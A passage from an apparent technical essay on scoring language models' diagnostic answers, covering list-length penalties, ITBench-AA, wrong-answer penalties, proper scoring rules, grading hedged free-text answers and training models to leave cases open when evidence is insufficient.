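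A value of 0.65 means a reader would be equally happy with a list of two that is certain to include the truth and a single name that has a 65% chance of being right. At 0.80, two names still give the highest expected score for the checkout, but that score rises from 0.42 to 0.52, and a second cause becomes worth adding at a probability of 0.10 instead of about 0.22.

But aversion to variable scores is an odd reason to reward a diagnosis. Neither doctor in the example gives the patient any information about which condition it is. The doctor who names both deserves more credit mainly because an honest list is more likely to lead to a test, and the amount of extra credit should depend on the test.

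The right value also differs between readers, so it would make sense to ask them. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes two procedures for working out a user's attitude to answers that contain several possibilities. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the trade-off between accuracy and precision, and applies the same measure to single answers, sets and probabilities.

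A harder problem is that u65 gives a correct list of two the same credit, 0.65, whether the true illness is a cold or a heart attack. In 2014, *Credal Model Averaging for classification* reported that there was no way to assess such classifiers when some mistakes were worse than others. The problem is still not fully solved. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026), which uses utility-discounted accuracy, reports no known extension to unequal rewards that both has the desired properties and makes the best list easy to compute. A per-cause penalty is simpler, because the evaluator can set a separate reward and penalty for each illness.

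### Ten-name lists and the case for coverage

Early studies of medical diagnosis relied heavily on hit-in-list scores. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed lists that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced in mid-2023 for 392 published cases. Doctors had marked a diagnosis as correct if it matched the final one or was close enough to lead to suitable treatment.

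| Model | Correct diagnosis in the list | Correct diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.7% | 54.6% |
| Bard | 68.6% | 31.4% |
| LLaMA2 | 54.6% | 23.0% |

LLaMA2 needed its whole list to match the number of correct diagnoses GPT-4 made with its first diagnosis alone. A hit-in-list score published without list lengths could make these two performances look equal.

GPT-4's lists contained 340 correct diagnoses and 3,563 incorrect ones, or almost ten names per case. The lists included the correct diagnosis in 86.7% of cases, which is the relevant figure for a reader willing to consider ten illnesses, but their precision was only about 9%. Their F1 would be about 0.16, and giving only the first name would have raised it to 0.55. These scores don't prove that GPT-4 over-listed, because lists so close to ten names suggest that the researchers fixed the length.

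A longer list doesn't guarantee a better hit-in-list score. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 four times on each of 75 hospital cases and pooled the answers. GPT-3.5 listed 30 different diagnoses on average and included the correct one in 48% of cases. GPT-4 listed about 15 and included it in 68%. The doctors who had discussed the cases listed about 17, so long lists were normal for these unusually difficult patients. These models are now very old, and their scores don't show how current ones perform.

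There is still a good argument for rewarding coverage. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, point out that people often want several candidates to compare, test or combine. In their diagnosis task, a model makes five attempts at each of 302 difficult cases, listing up to seven diagnoses per attempt. Its score is the share of a doctor's list of possible diagnoses that it finds across all five attempts, and repeating a diagnosis in different words does not raise the score.

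They compared 24 combinations of model and settings. In four of their five tasks, including diagnosis, the combination with the best coverage after one attempt did not have the best coverage after the full number of attempts. Someone who wants a broad set of ideas could therefore choose the wrong model by comparing only single answers.

The argument depends on what the reader will do with the set. Five attempts can produce 35 names, and wrong ones don't lower the coverage score, although Le Bronnec and Yokota measure precision separately. That suits a medical team looking for ideas it might have missed, but not an engineer who wants to know what to repair. The medical reference answer is a list of plausible diagnoses, while the checkout's is the one diagnosis that proved true. Finding more of the plausible diagnoses is therefore a real achievement, but naming all five possible causes of a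 checkout failure is not.

### ITBench-AA

Computer operations now has a prominent benchmark that penalises extra names. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA*, launched on 27 May 2026, tests models on 59 failures in systems run by Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Forty of the tasks are public. Artificial Analysis is an independent testing firm, and IBM supplied the data and the reference answers.

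For each failure, the model gets a snapshot of the system's alerts, events, measurements, logs and layout. It investigates by typing commands, with a limit of 100 turns, and then submits a list of components as its diagnosis. Its instructions are to list the smallest set of independent root causes. In one task, customers cannot reach the shop's front page. The alerts show when the trouble began, and the logs show a problem with traffic on its way to the front page. The correct answer is a single network rule, found in the configuration files, that blocks this traffic.

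The score is precision at full recall, so a model that names the network rule and one other component earns 0.50. Each model attempts every task three times, and its overall score is the average over all 177 runs.

| Model at launch | Score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 31 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 42% | Not given |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37% | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30% | 83 |

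Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated too much tended to add false positives. Some listed symptoms that appeared at the same time as the failure as causes. Others found the real cause but also listed the mechanism behind it, such as the controller of Chaos Mesh, a tool for creating faults on purpose.

Blaming that controller is an understandable mistake, because it did set off the simulated failure and a thorough investigator might well mention it. The benchmark counts this answer as a false positive because the task is to find the broken component. A real checkout failure would usually have no such tool behind it, so part of this over-inclusion may come from the simulation. Naming unrelated symptoms is a clearer error, and engineers would encounter it in practice.

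The link between long investigations and low scores is also only a correlation. A struggling model will probably take more turns and name more components. Testing the explanation would require stopping the same model at different points and comparing its lists.

Scores have risen since the launch. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The gap between first and second is about one run out of 177, too small to show which model is better. GPT-6 Astra took the fewest turns, 12.9 on average, but wasn't among the top three. In the original *ITBench*, agents resolved 11.4% of comparable scenarios, though the tasks and scoring differed.

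A single ITBench-AA score can't distinguish missed causes from extra ones. A model that names exactly the right component in half its runs and misses it in the rest would score 50%, and so would a model that always finds the right component but always adds one wrong one. An engineer would find these two models very different to work with. Publishing the share of runs with full recall, along with the average precision of those runs, would distinguish them.

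Another scoring rule was available. Three months before the launch, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, reported recall on 310 ITBench investigations. Their reasons were that engineers prefer recall to F1 and that the models named at most three to five causes anyway. Average recall was 75.5% for Gemini-3-Flash, 28.6% for Kimi-K2 and 12.4% for GPT-OSS-120B.

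Capping the list at five reduces the problem of long lists but doesn't remove it. If a failure has one root cause, a list of five that includes it has a recall of 1 and would score 0.20 on ITBench-AA. Either score can be appropriate, depending on how the list is used. An engineer who can rule out each suspect with one command may prefer high recall, while a program that restarts every component on the list needs high precision.

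### Penalties for wrong answers

None of the benchmarks so far gives a model a reason to abstain. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem is general, because accuracy scores encourage language models to guess. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that blamed the payment provider for every checkout failure would average 0.08 points per failure, while one that asked for more evidence would get none.

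Better models won't eliminate the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have an answer that no model can work out, however capable. The identical tickets that say only "customers cannot pay" are an example. False answers are not inevitable, though, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But developers who choose between models by accuracy alone will prefer the one that guesses.

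The remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*x*. By the inclusion threshold, with B = 1 and C = *x*, answering pays when the probability of being right is greater than *x* ÷ (1 + *x*). If the evaluator wants models to answer only above some threshold *t*, then *x* ÷ (1 + *x*) has to equal *t*, which gives

penalty = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

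The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of *t* = 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. At *t* = 0.5, blaming the release has an expected score of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so the model should abstain. At *t* = 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.25 and the expected score of the same answer rises to 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25.

The penalty for errors is the only rule in the tables whose best answer follows directly from what the reader gains and loses, because the penalty matches the inclusion threshold.

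The penalty works for lists only if it applies to each false name. Suppose an evaluator keeps a hit-in-list score and only subtracts a point when the list misses the true cause. Naming the release alone then scores −0.20 on average, naming the release and the database scores 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and naming all five causes scores 1.00. A penalty meant to stop guessing would instead push the model to name every cause, because the full list always includes the true one.

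The prompt also needs to include the penalty, because the penalty determines whether a model should answer at a confidence of 0.40. Without it, the model has to guess which threshold applies, and two models with the same knowledge could get very different scores.

Large penalties also make scores noisier. Suppose a model always answers and is right 95% of the time. At *t* = 0.9, each mistake cancels nine correct answers, so the model's expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50. On a test of 59 questions, chance would typically move that score by about 0.28 in either direction, ten times as much as it would move the accuracy. A benchmark of that size could not rank models reliably with a penalty this large.

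Some evaluators now score errors separately from accuracy. The Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on a test of factual knowledge a weight of 10% and avoiding false answers a weight of 5%. The second part depends on how often a model answers wrongly, instead of declining, when it doesn't get a question right. Artificial Analysis says its Decision Index, for models that choose between fixed options, also includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline.

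These weights imply a confidence threshold for answering that depends on the model's other results. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gets 50 right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Answering one more question instead of declining adds about 0.05 points to its index if it is right and subtracts 0.10 if it is wrong, so it should answer only if its chance of being right is above about two in three. For a model with 20 right, 40 wrong and 40 declined, the threshold is a little under one half. Stronger models therefore need more confidence than weaker ones before a guess raises their expected score, which the designers may not have intended.

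### Scoring probabilities

A list with stated probabilities lets each reader apply their own threshold, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one. The evaluator does need a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. A score equal to the probability the model assigned to the true cause would reward exaggeration. With the checkout's original probabilities, the model would score 0.27 on average by reporting them honestly and 0.40 by claiming to be certain of the release.

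A proper scoring rule is one under which a model gets its best expected score by stating the probabilities it actually holds. The best known is the Brier score. For each cause, the evaluator takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true cause and 0 for the others, squares it, and adds up the results:

Brier loss = sum of (stated probability − outcome)² over all causes

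The loss is 0 for complete certainty in the true cause and 2 for complete certainty in a false one, so lower is better. To compare an unranked list of four causes, the table assigns each cause a probability of 0.25.

| Answer | Loss if the release is at fault | Loss if the certificate is at fault | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest probabilities | 0.466 | 0.966 | 0.734 |
| Four causes at 0.25 each | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.790 |
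| Five causes at 0.20 each | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Certain of the release | 0 | 2.000 | 1.200 |

Honest probabilities have the lowest expected loss, but not the lowest loss in every case. If the certificate turns out to be at fault, a model that gave all five causes the same probability has a lower loss than the honest one. An evaluator therefore needs many cases to learn much about a model from its Brier score.

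The reason that honesty wins on average becomes clear when the expected loss is split in two. If *p* is the actual probability of each cause and *q* the stated one, then

expected loss = (1 − sum of *p*²) + sum of (*q* − *p*)²

The first part is 0.734 for the checkout and reflects how uncertain the case is. No answer based on the same evidence can reduce it. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong probabilities. It is zero for honest probabilities, 0.066 for equal ones and 0.466 for certainty in the release.

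The Brier score also separates a list that includes the right cause from a confident wrong answer, which exact match scores the same. When the certificate is at fault, the four-cause list has a loss of 0.75, while confidently blaming the release has a loss of 2. The Brier score still gives little credit for an uninformative list, since the four-cause list does only slightly better on average than giving every cause the same probability.

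The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is harsher. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the true cause. For the checkout, the expected loss is 2.10 bits for honest probabilities, which is the entropy calculated earlier, and 2.32 bits for equal ones. Anyone who claims to be certain of the release has an infinite expected loss, because the loss is infinite whenever the failure has another cause. This severity suits cases where ruling out a deadly illness too early would be a disaster, but giving the true cause zero probability just once in a thousand cases makes a model's average loss infinite.

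### When the stated probabilities are unreliable

A scoring rule that depends on language models' stated probabilities may seem worthless, because the models are bad at stating them. Gao and colleagues found large calibration errors in older models, and Munot found inconsistent probabilities in much newer ones.

But a proper scoring rule measures how good the model's probabilities are, and bad ones raise the loss, so the rule doesn't need to assume they are good. Leaving the probabilities out doesn't solve the problem either. A model that decides whether to put the database on its list is still judging whether the database is probable enough, and the evaluator can't see how it made that judgment.

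The objection is stronger when the evaluator wants to know how well a model diagnoses. Suppose a model always ranks the release, the most likely cause, first, but gives it a probability of 0.90 and the other four causes 0.025 each. Its expected Brier loss is 1.06, worse than the 0.80 of a model that uses no information about the case and gives all five causes the same probability. The overconfident model is still more useful to an engineer who ignores its probabilities and checks its first suggestion.

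An evaluator can separate the two skills by adjusting the model's probabilities before scoring them. If past cases show that the model is right 40% of the time when it gives a cause 0.90, the evaluator can replace the 0.90 with 0.40 and divide the remaining 0.60 equally among the other causes. The expected loss falls from 1.06 to 0.75, close to the best possible 0.734. The difference between the two losses measures the model's overconfidence, and the adjusted loss measures how much its diagnoses reveal about the cause. The evaluator must estimate the adjustment from cases other than the ones being scored, which requires many failures with known causes.

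This correction works only if the model's probabilities mean roughly the same thing from one case to the next. If moving a cause from third place to first changes its probability by 40 percentage points, no single adjustment can fix that. A Brier score then still judges the probabilities fairly, but ranked lists or single answers would be a better test of the model's diagnostic knowledge.

Probabilities taken from another model can rank diagnoses less accurately than the list's own order. Hirosawa and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, calculate how predictable each diagnosis on the 2023 lists was as a continuation of the case description. Correct diagnoses were more predictable on average. But among GPT-4's lists that included the correct diagnosis, the small model ranked it first in only 24%, while GPT-4 had listed it first in 63%. The small model's scores partly reflected how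 common a disease's name is and how many words the name has. A larger or medically trained model might do better, but Hirosawa and colleagues tested only this one.

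## Grading hedged answers written in free text

An evaluator can apply a scoring rule only after identifying which causes an answer names. This is often unclear in free text, so a grader (a person or another language model) has to interpret the answer first.

### What a grader has to decide

Suppose a model diagnoses the failed checkout like this: "The timing points to the new release. An expired certificate would cause the same error, and I can't exclude database overload or a network fault." One grader takes this as a diagnosis of a single cause, the release, with three alternatives mentioned for completeness. Another counts four causes. Both readings are reasonable, but they lead to different F1 scores:

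| Reading | F1 if the release was at fault | F1 if the certificate was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| One cause | 1.00 | 0 |
| Four causes | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the checkout's original probabilities, the two graders' average scores for this answer would be 0.40 and 0.37. Similar averages are therefore poor evidence that graders interpret answers the same way.

These graders disagree about which causes the answer asserts and which it only mentions. Searching for the names of causes doesn't settle this, because a search for "certificate" also matches "the certificate is still valid". *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a medical benchmark, gives a negated diagnosis a score of zero. Another precaution is to interpret the answer and mark it in separate steps. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a language model first extracts the final committed answer, or records that there was none, and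 a later step compares it with the reference answer.

The grader must also decide whether the answer ranks its causes. The sample answer favours the release but gives no clear order for the other three. Order affects the score under a rule like the one in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), which gives 100 points if the true diagnosis comes first and 50 if it appears anywhere else. Asking the model for a ranking is easier than inferring one. *DynamicDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a test of diagnosis from videos of neurological patients, asked for one primary diagnosis and up to three alternatives, and scored only the primary one.

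Two names may refer to the same cause. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of software failures, groups aliases together and counts any name in the group as the root cause. Vague names are harder to grade. Tran and colleagues describe a model that blamed a file upload failure on a "backend service, API, or database", when the cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic between servers. They warn that automatic measures based on shared words can give a high score to an answer that repeats the symptoms but gets the cause wrong. Seegers and colleagues asked their engineers whether the hypothesis would lead to a fix in the right place, which is a better test for such answers.

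### SimpleQA and its revision

The best-known grading instructions for hedged answers come from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A language model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Wei and colleagues allowed hedging and guessing only if the answer fully included the reference answer and contained "no incorrect information or contradictions". One example asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. An answer that offers Malia and Sasha, then Malia and Jackie, then Joey and Malia counts as incorrect, even though the first pair is right. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives a similar example about a football match. An answer that names the right goalscorer but adds that another player may have scored too counts as incorrect, "even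 if the contradiction is hedged".

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions and revised the grading instructions. To find answers that the grader marked inconsistently, they had it mark each one ten times with high randomness, then examined those with the most disagreement. Under their revised rule, an answer may mention several candidates if it "eventually commits to a single candidate answer, and that answer is correct". An answer that commits to a wrong candidate is incorrect, however hedged the wording, and one that commits to none counts as not attempted. The answer with three pairs of names therefore moved from incorrect to not attempted.

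Applied to the checkout, with the certificate at fault, the two sets of instructions give these grades:

| Answer | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Probably the certificate, though it could be the release. | Incorrect, on a strict reading | Correct |
| It's either the release, the database, the certificate or the network. | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| It's either the release or the database. | Incorrect | Not attempted |
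| Both the release and the certificate failed. | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Probably the release, though it could be the certificate. | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The change can affect a model's score even if its answers stay the same. Both benchmarks take the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model with 50 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 20 lists that commit to no answer would score 0.50 if the lists counted as incorrect and 0.56 if they counted as not attempted.

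Haas and colleagues wanted a model to gain nothing by listing guesses. That is sensible for both benchmarks, since they measure only factual recall, and someone who asks for a date of birth has little use for four possible dates. But in diagnosis, where a list can be justified, the revised rule gives the same grade to a list that includes the true cause, a list that omits it and "I don't know". The published results don't separate these answers either. For example, the 64.5% under "Hedged" for Claude Opus 4 is the share of questions it did not attempt, so it could be made up of refusals, lists or both.

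### How other graders treat several guesses

*LiveNewsBench* (2026), which tests models on recent news, still uses the original 2024 SimpleQA wording on hedging. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a grader may choose "not attempted" only when the model gives no answer at all, so listing several answers without committing to one presumably can't count as an abstention.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used a rule close to the revised one. They had ten models search fictional documents, some of which contradicted each other, and told the grader to grade the answer a model committed to. A stated preference counted as a choice even if the model hedged it, and mentioning the right answer as an alternative got no credit. When a model replied only that one source named Maren Morrow and another named Ines Ashdown, the grader recorded "no choice".

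Reporting "no choice" as a separate grade turned out to be important, because a model can avoid wrong answers by not choosing. In one condition, GLM-5 chose no wrong answers on 200 questions, but it was right on only 60 and made no choice on the other 140. When the models had to search for the evidence themselves, the share of answers with no choice ranged from 3% for Claude Opus 5 to 89% for GLM-5.

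A model's instructions also affect how many hedged answers reach the grader. The research group Epoch AI uses the revised grading prompt, but according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI tells models there is no penalty for being wrong and asks for a single best guess. In AA-Omniscience, models are instead told to answer only if they are confident. A model that is 40% sure of an answer should therefore give it in the first test and probably decline in the second.

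### Matching the question to the grading guidance

In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommend writing the question and its grading guidance together. If the guidance requires at least two of five items, the question has to ask for two. The guidance for a narrow question should also leave out extra facts, because an automated grader may mark down an answer that omits them.

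In the checkout case, a list is a reasonable answer to "What could be wrong?" If the reference answer is one cause and the scoring penalises additional ones, the model loses points for answering the question it was asked. The prompt "Name the one most likely cause" would suit that reference, and "Name every cause worth checking before the next release" would suit a reference with several causes.

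Before finalising a test, the institute usually has people or models answer the questions in two or three rounds and revises the material after each one. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen take difficulty in grading as a sign that the guidance needs work. So if two graders disagreed about the sample checkout answer, the guidance should be revised to specify whether "I can't exclude" counts as naming a cause.

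Some disagreement will remain even with good guidance. AISI's *Model Grading*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software, warns that a grader model's marks for borderline answers can change from run to run. It recommends reducing the grader's randomness and grading repeatedly to see how much the marks vary. Evaluators can also use several grader models and accept a mark only if more than half agree on it. But a majority vote doesn't fix ambiguous guidance, since the graders may all interpret it in the same arbitrary way.

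### When the reference answer is incomplete

Suppose the shop's certificate expired because the new release had disabled its automatic renewal, but the engineer who fixed the failure recorded only "expired certificate", which became the reference answer. A model that names the release as the cause is correct, but a grader who has only the engineer's record will mark it wrong. The institute's sample grading prompt would make this worse because it includes instructions to treat the guidance as exhaustive and not to use outside information. Those instructions make grading consistent, but they depend on the reference being complete.

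Even simple factual questions can have more than one defensible answer. Wei and colleagues accepted only questions with a single, indisputable answer, yet estimated that about 3% of their questions were faulty. One was about when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, but the car had appeared in two different years. Haas and colleagues later removed questions whose sources supported more than one answer. Diagnostic tests can't solve the problem by removing such cases, because they are the ones that show how a model handles uncertainty.

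One remedy is to grade answers against a list of acceptable alternatives. For DynamicDx, clinical experts who had not seen any model's output listed the accepted diagnoses for each case. Answers that identified only the broad family of diseases received partial credit. *DDX-TRACE* uses a finer scale, with three points for the exact diagnosis, two for a near match and one for another condition on the reference list of possible diagnoses.

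Evaluators will still miss some alternatives. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found gaps in its answer lists because many models kept giving the same valid synonym. Agreement between models is a good reason to check the reference, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong, since models also share mistakes, as they did on the materials problems in FrontierMat. If evaluators change the rules after seeing answers, Jiang and colleagues advise them to keep the original ratings and regrade every affected answer. Otherwise the new alternative would benefit only the models whose answers revealed it.

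An answer key can also omit a cause that was reasonable at the time but later proved false. Labels tied to the available evidence, like those Li and colleagues gave the emergency diagnoses, keep a model from losing recall over something it couldn't have known, but they can't add a suspicion that the hospital never recorded. To capture such suspicions, someone has to read the evidence available at the time and list the causes still worth considering, preferably without knowing the outcome.

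The third remedy is the separate mark for "suspected, not confirmed" that Li and colleagues proposed. *ClinDEF* (2025) already has a similar rule. When the evidence is insufficient, a diagnosis can earn full marks for accuracy if the model labels it "preliminary" or "to be ruled out" and justifies it. However, another part of the rubric requires at least three reasonable alternatives for full marks, which encourages a model to list three even when the evidence supports only one.

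A "suspected" mark also needs to carry a penalty, or a model could attach it to every cause. An evaluator could require a probability above 0.5 for a cause the model asserts and above 0.1 for one it marks as suspected. The best answer in the original checkout case would then assert nothing and mark the release, the database, the certificate and the network as suspected. Over many cases, the evaluator could check how often suspected causes prove true.

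### A protocol with five outcomes

The following protocol keeps a list that includes the true cause separate from both a confident error and an abstention:

1. State in the prompt what a true cause gains and a false one costs, and whether the model may abstain.
2. Before seeing any answers, write a reference for each case with its aliases and acceptable alternatives.
3. Extract the causes that each answer asserts, suspects or rules out, without looking at the reference.
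4. Sort the answer into one of the five outcomes below.
5. Report all five shares and the average number of causes named, separately for cases with and without discriminating evidence.

| Outcome | Example when the certificate is at fault |
|---|---|
| Correct and committed | Probably the certificate, possibly the release. |
| Correct within a list | The release, the database, the certificate or the network. |
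| Wrong and committed | Probably the release, possibly the certificate. |
| Wrong list | The release, the database or the network. |
| Abstention | I can't tell yet. Check the certificate's expiry date first. |

An answer that states a favourite counts as committed, so a ranked list is committed to the first cause it names. The evaluator should count the causes named in committed answers too, because a model could put one cause first and add nine others. The position of the true cause is also worth recording, since a reader working down the list would still find it if it came second. When two causes acted together, an answer must name both to count as correct and committed.

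Suppose two models each diagnose 100 checkout failures, with causes in the original proportions. They see each failure twice, first with only the error message and then with evidence that identifies the cause. Model A gives its usual four-cause list. Model C first names the release or the database, then names a single cause once it has the evidence.

| Outcome | Model A, error message only | Model A, with evidence | Model C, error message only | Model C, with evidence |
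|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and committed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Correct within a list | 92 | 92 | 65 | 0 |
| Wrong and committed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong list | 8 | 8 | 35 | 0 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of causes | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Model A would again have the higher hit-in-list score, 92% to 80%, but the full table shows that only Model C's answers varied with the evidence. If the stated penalty for a false cause is a quarter of the gain from a true one, Model A averages 0.15 points per answer and Model C about 0.63.

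Several of these steps have precedents. Wei and colleagues suggest letting each user set the penalty for wrong answers to suit their purpose. Xiao and Yu graded committed answers and reported non-choices separately. In DynamicDx, the experts wrote the references without seeing the models' answers. The models diagnosed the same patients with and without the decisive test results, and having those results raised accuracy by 39 to 59 percentage points. These precedents show that the steps are practical, but not that combining them helps people choose better between models. Splitting lists into right and wrong ones, hiding the reference during extraction and reporting the number of causes beside every outcome are proposals based on reasoning.

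The evidence that automated graders are reliable is also stronger for short factual answers than for diagnoses. Wei and colleagues disagreed with their grader on only two of 300 answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) has separate grading instructions for questions with one answer, several answers or an ambiguous meaning, and its grader model agreed with a person in 98% to 100% of cases. In DynamicDx, agreement was 91.5% on the 71 diagnoses checked, even though the grader only had to judge one primary diagnosis. Deciding whether an answer commits to one diagnosis or lists several is probably harder, so evaluators should have two people sort a sample of answers independently and publish how often they agree.

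## Reducing over-inclusion without encouraging guesses

The easiest way to shorten a model's lists is to tell it to name one cause. For the checkout, naming only the release instead of four causes removes most of the false leads, but the answer then misses the actual cause in 60% of failures instead of 8%.

To evaluate any remedy for over-inclusion, researchers therefore need to count the unsupported causes it removes, as well as the confident errors it adds and the dangerous conditions it drops.

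### Gathering evidence first

New evidence can make a list of diagnoses both shorter and more accurate, while cutting names only makes it shorter. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test how well models gather evidence. The model starts with two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which it cannot change. Another model has the full case and reveals findings only on request. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come from a US health system.

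A grader model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or higher passes. An answer that adds an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one gets at most 3, so hedging with a list of unrelated diagnoses fails.

| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
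| o3 in a panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In the panel, one model plays five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of three diagnoses with probabilities, and the second picks the tests that best distinguish them. The third looks for evidence against the favourite, the fourth vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. With a budget, the panel matched o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost. Nori and colleagues read some of the cases and found that o3 without the panel ordered reasonable tests, but not the ones that reduced its uncertainty most per dollar.

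An engineer can make the same comparison for the checkout. Checking whether the release is to blame would give 0.97 bits of information, and checking whether the certificate has expired would give 0.61. But if the first check takes 20 minutes and the second takes one, the certificate check gives over 12 times as much information per minute, so she should do it first.

The models are now old, and the physicians were generalists who faced very rare cases and weren't allowed to search for help. A bigger limitation is that Nori and colleagues included no healthy patients, so they could not measure how often the panel would diagnose an illness that wasn't there. The cheap panel's final diagnosis was wrong in a fifth of cases. The test shows that models can give one correct diagnosis instead of a list when the evidence is well chosen, but not that they can detect when the evidence is still too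 weak to give one.

### Learning when to close a case

Official investigators often end a report with "cause undetermined". *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) used such reports to teach a model when to withhold a conclusion. The October 2026 dataset has 731 cases: aviation, rail, shipping and chemical accidents, vehicle defects, and server failures. The model starts with a few items of evidence and the titles of the rest, and requests more over up to 15 turns. It must then close the case and state a cause, or leave it open and name what is missing.

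In one case, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found a weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of power for undetermined reasons. The untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, concluded that the engine had failed and treated the cause as settled.

Bi and colleagues first trained this model on 545 sample investigations written by GPT-6 Sol, which had been given the correct outcome of each case. They then trained it on its own attempts, with a reward based on whether it was right to close the case or leave it open, and small penalties for format errors. The results below come from 64 cases based on official reports, 23 of which had a determined cause.

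| | Untrained | After the samples | After the reward | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed when it should | 81.2% | 44.9% | 81.2% | 100% |
| Left open when it should | 18.7% | 93.5% | 85.4% | 58.5% |
| Named the right cause | 54% | 56% | 62% | 84% |
| Overstated the evidence | 97% | 35% | 38% | 91% |
| Right cause, not overstated | 3% | 43% | 36% | 9% |
| Discussed alternatives | 19% | 38% | 17% | 53% |

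The sample investigations made the model much more careful but not much better at finding causes. The share of its causal claims that cited real supporting evidence, the study's closest measure of over-inclusion, rose from 26% to 78%. But the model also committed too rarely, closing fewer than half of the cases it should have. The reward corrected that but made the model less than half as likely to discuss alternatives. The earlier version would have been more useful to a reader who needs to know what else could be wrong.

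Bi and colleagues tested whether the decisions followed the evidence by removing the items that a conclusion rested on and, for comparison, the same number of other items. After the first stage of training, the share of cases the model closed was 26 percentage points lower when the crucial items were removed than when other items were. After training with the reward, the difference was 16 points, and for Gemini it was 7. These figures are imprecise because there were only 23 cases.

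A model could do well by recognising the source of a case, because most US aviation and vehicle cases end undetermined, while most safety-board cases end with a cause. A rule that looks only at the source averages 83.0% across the two outcomes, almost the same as the fully trained model's 83.3%. Within each source, where such a rule can do no better than 50%, the model averaged 74.1%, so it had learned more than how to recognise the source.

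The measured rate of overstatement also depends on the judge. The figures in the table come from GPT-6 Sol, which had also written the sample investigations. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the rate was 55% for Gemini's answers and 11% for those from the model after the first stage. Training reduced the rate under both judges.

Such training can easily go wrong. When Bi and colleagues left out the sample investigations that ended undetermined, the model never left a case open. When they added a judge's score for the quality of the conclusion to every reward, the model closed only 17.4% of the cases it should have closed. Medical researchers have tried the same general approach. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfiDx, a model trained to recognise cases with too little clinical data for a definite diagnosis.

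### Checking whether the evidence is enough

A separate check can block an unsupported diagnosis without retraining the model. For example, the system by Feng and colleagues requires a model to quote the patient's record before submitting a diagnosis. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a simpler check from August 2026, a fixed rule that flags a confident diagnosis when the case contains no laboratory results.

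Yin tested the rule on 20 fictional cases, ten textbook and ten hard. After calibration, it flagged all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct, and none of the other 17. This is encouraging but very little evidence. A rule that catches only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight, and a rule that wrongly flags 16% of sound diagnoses would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 17.

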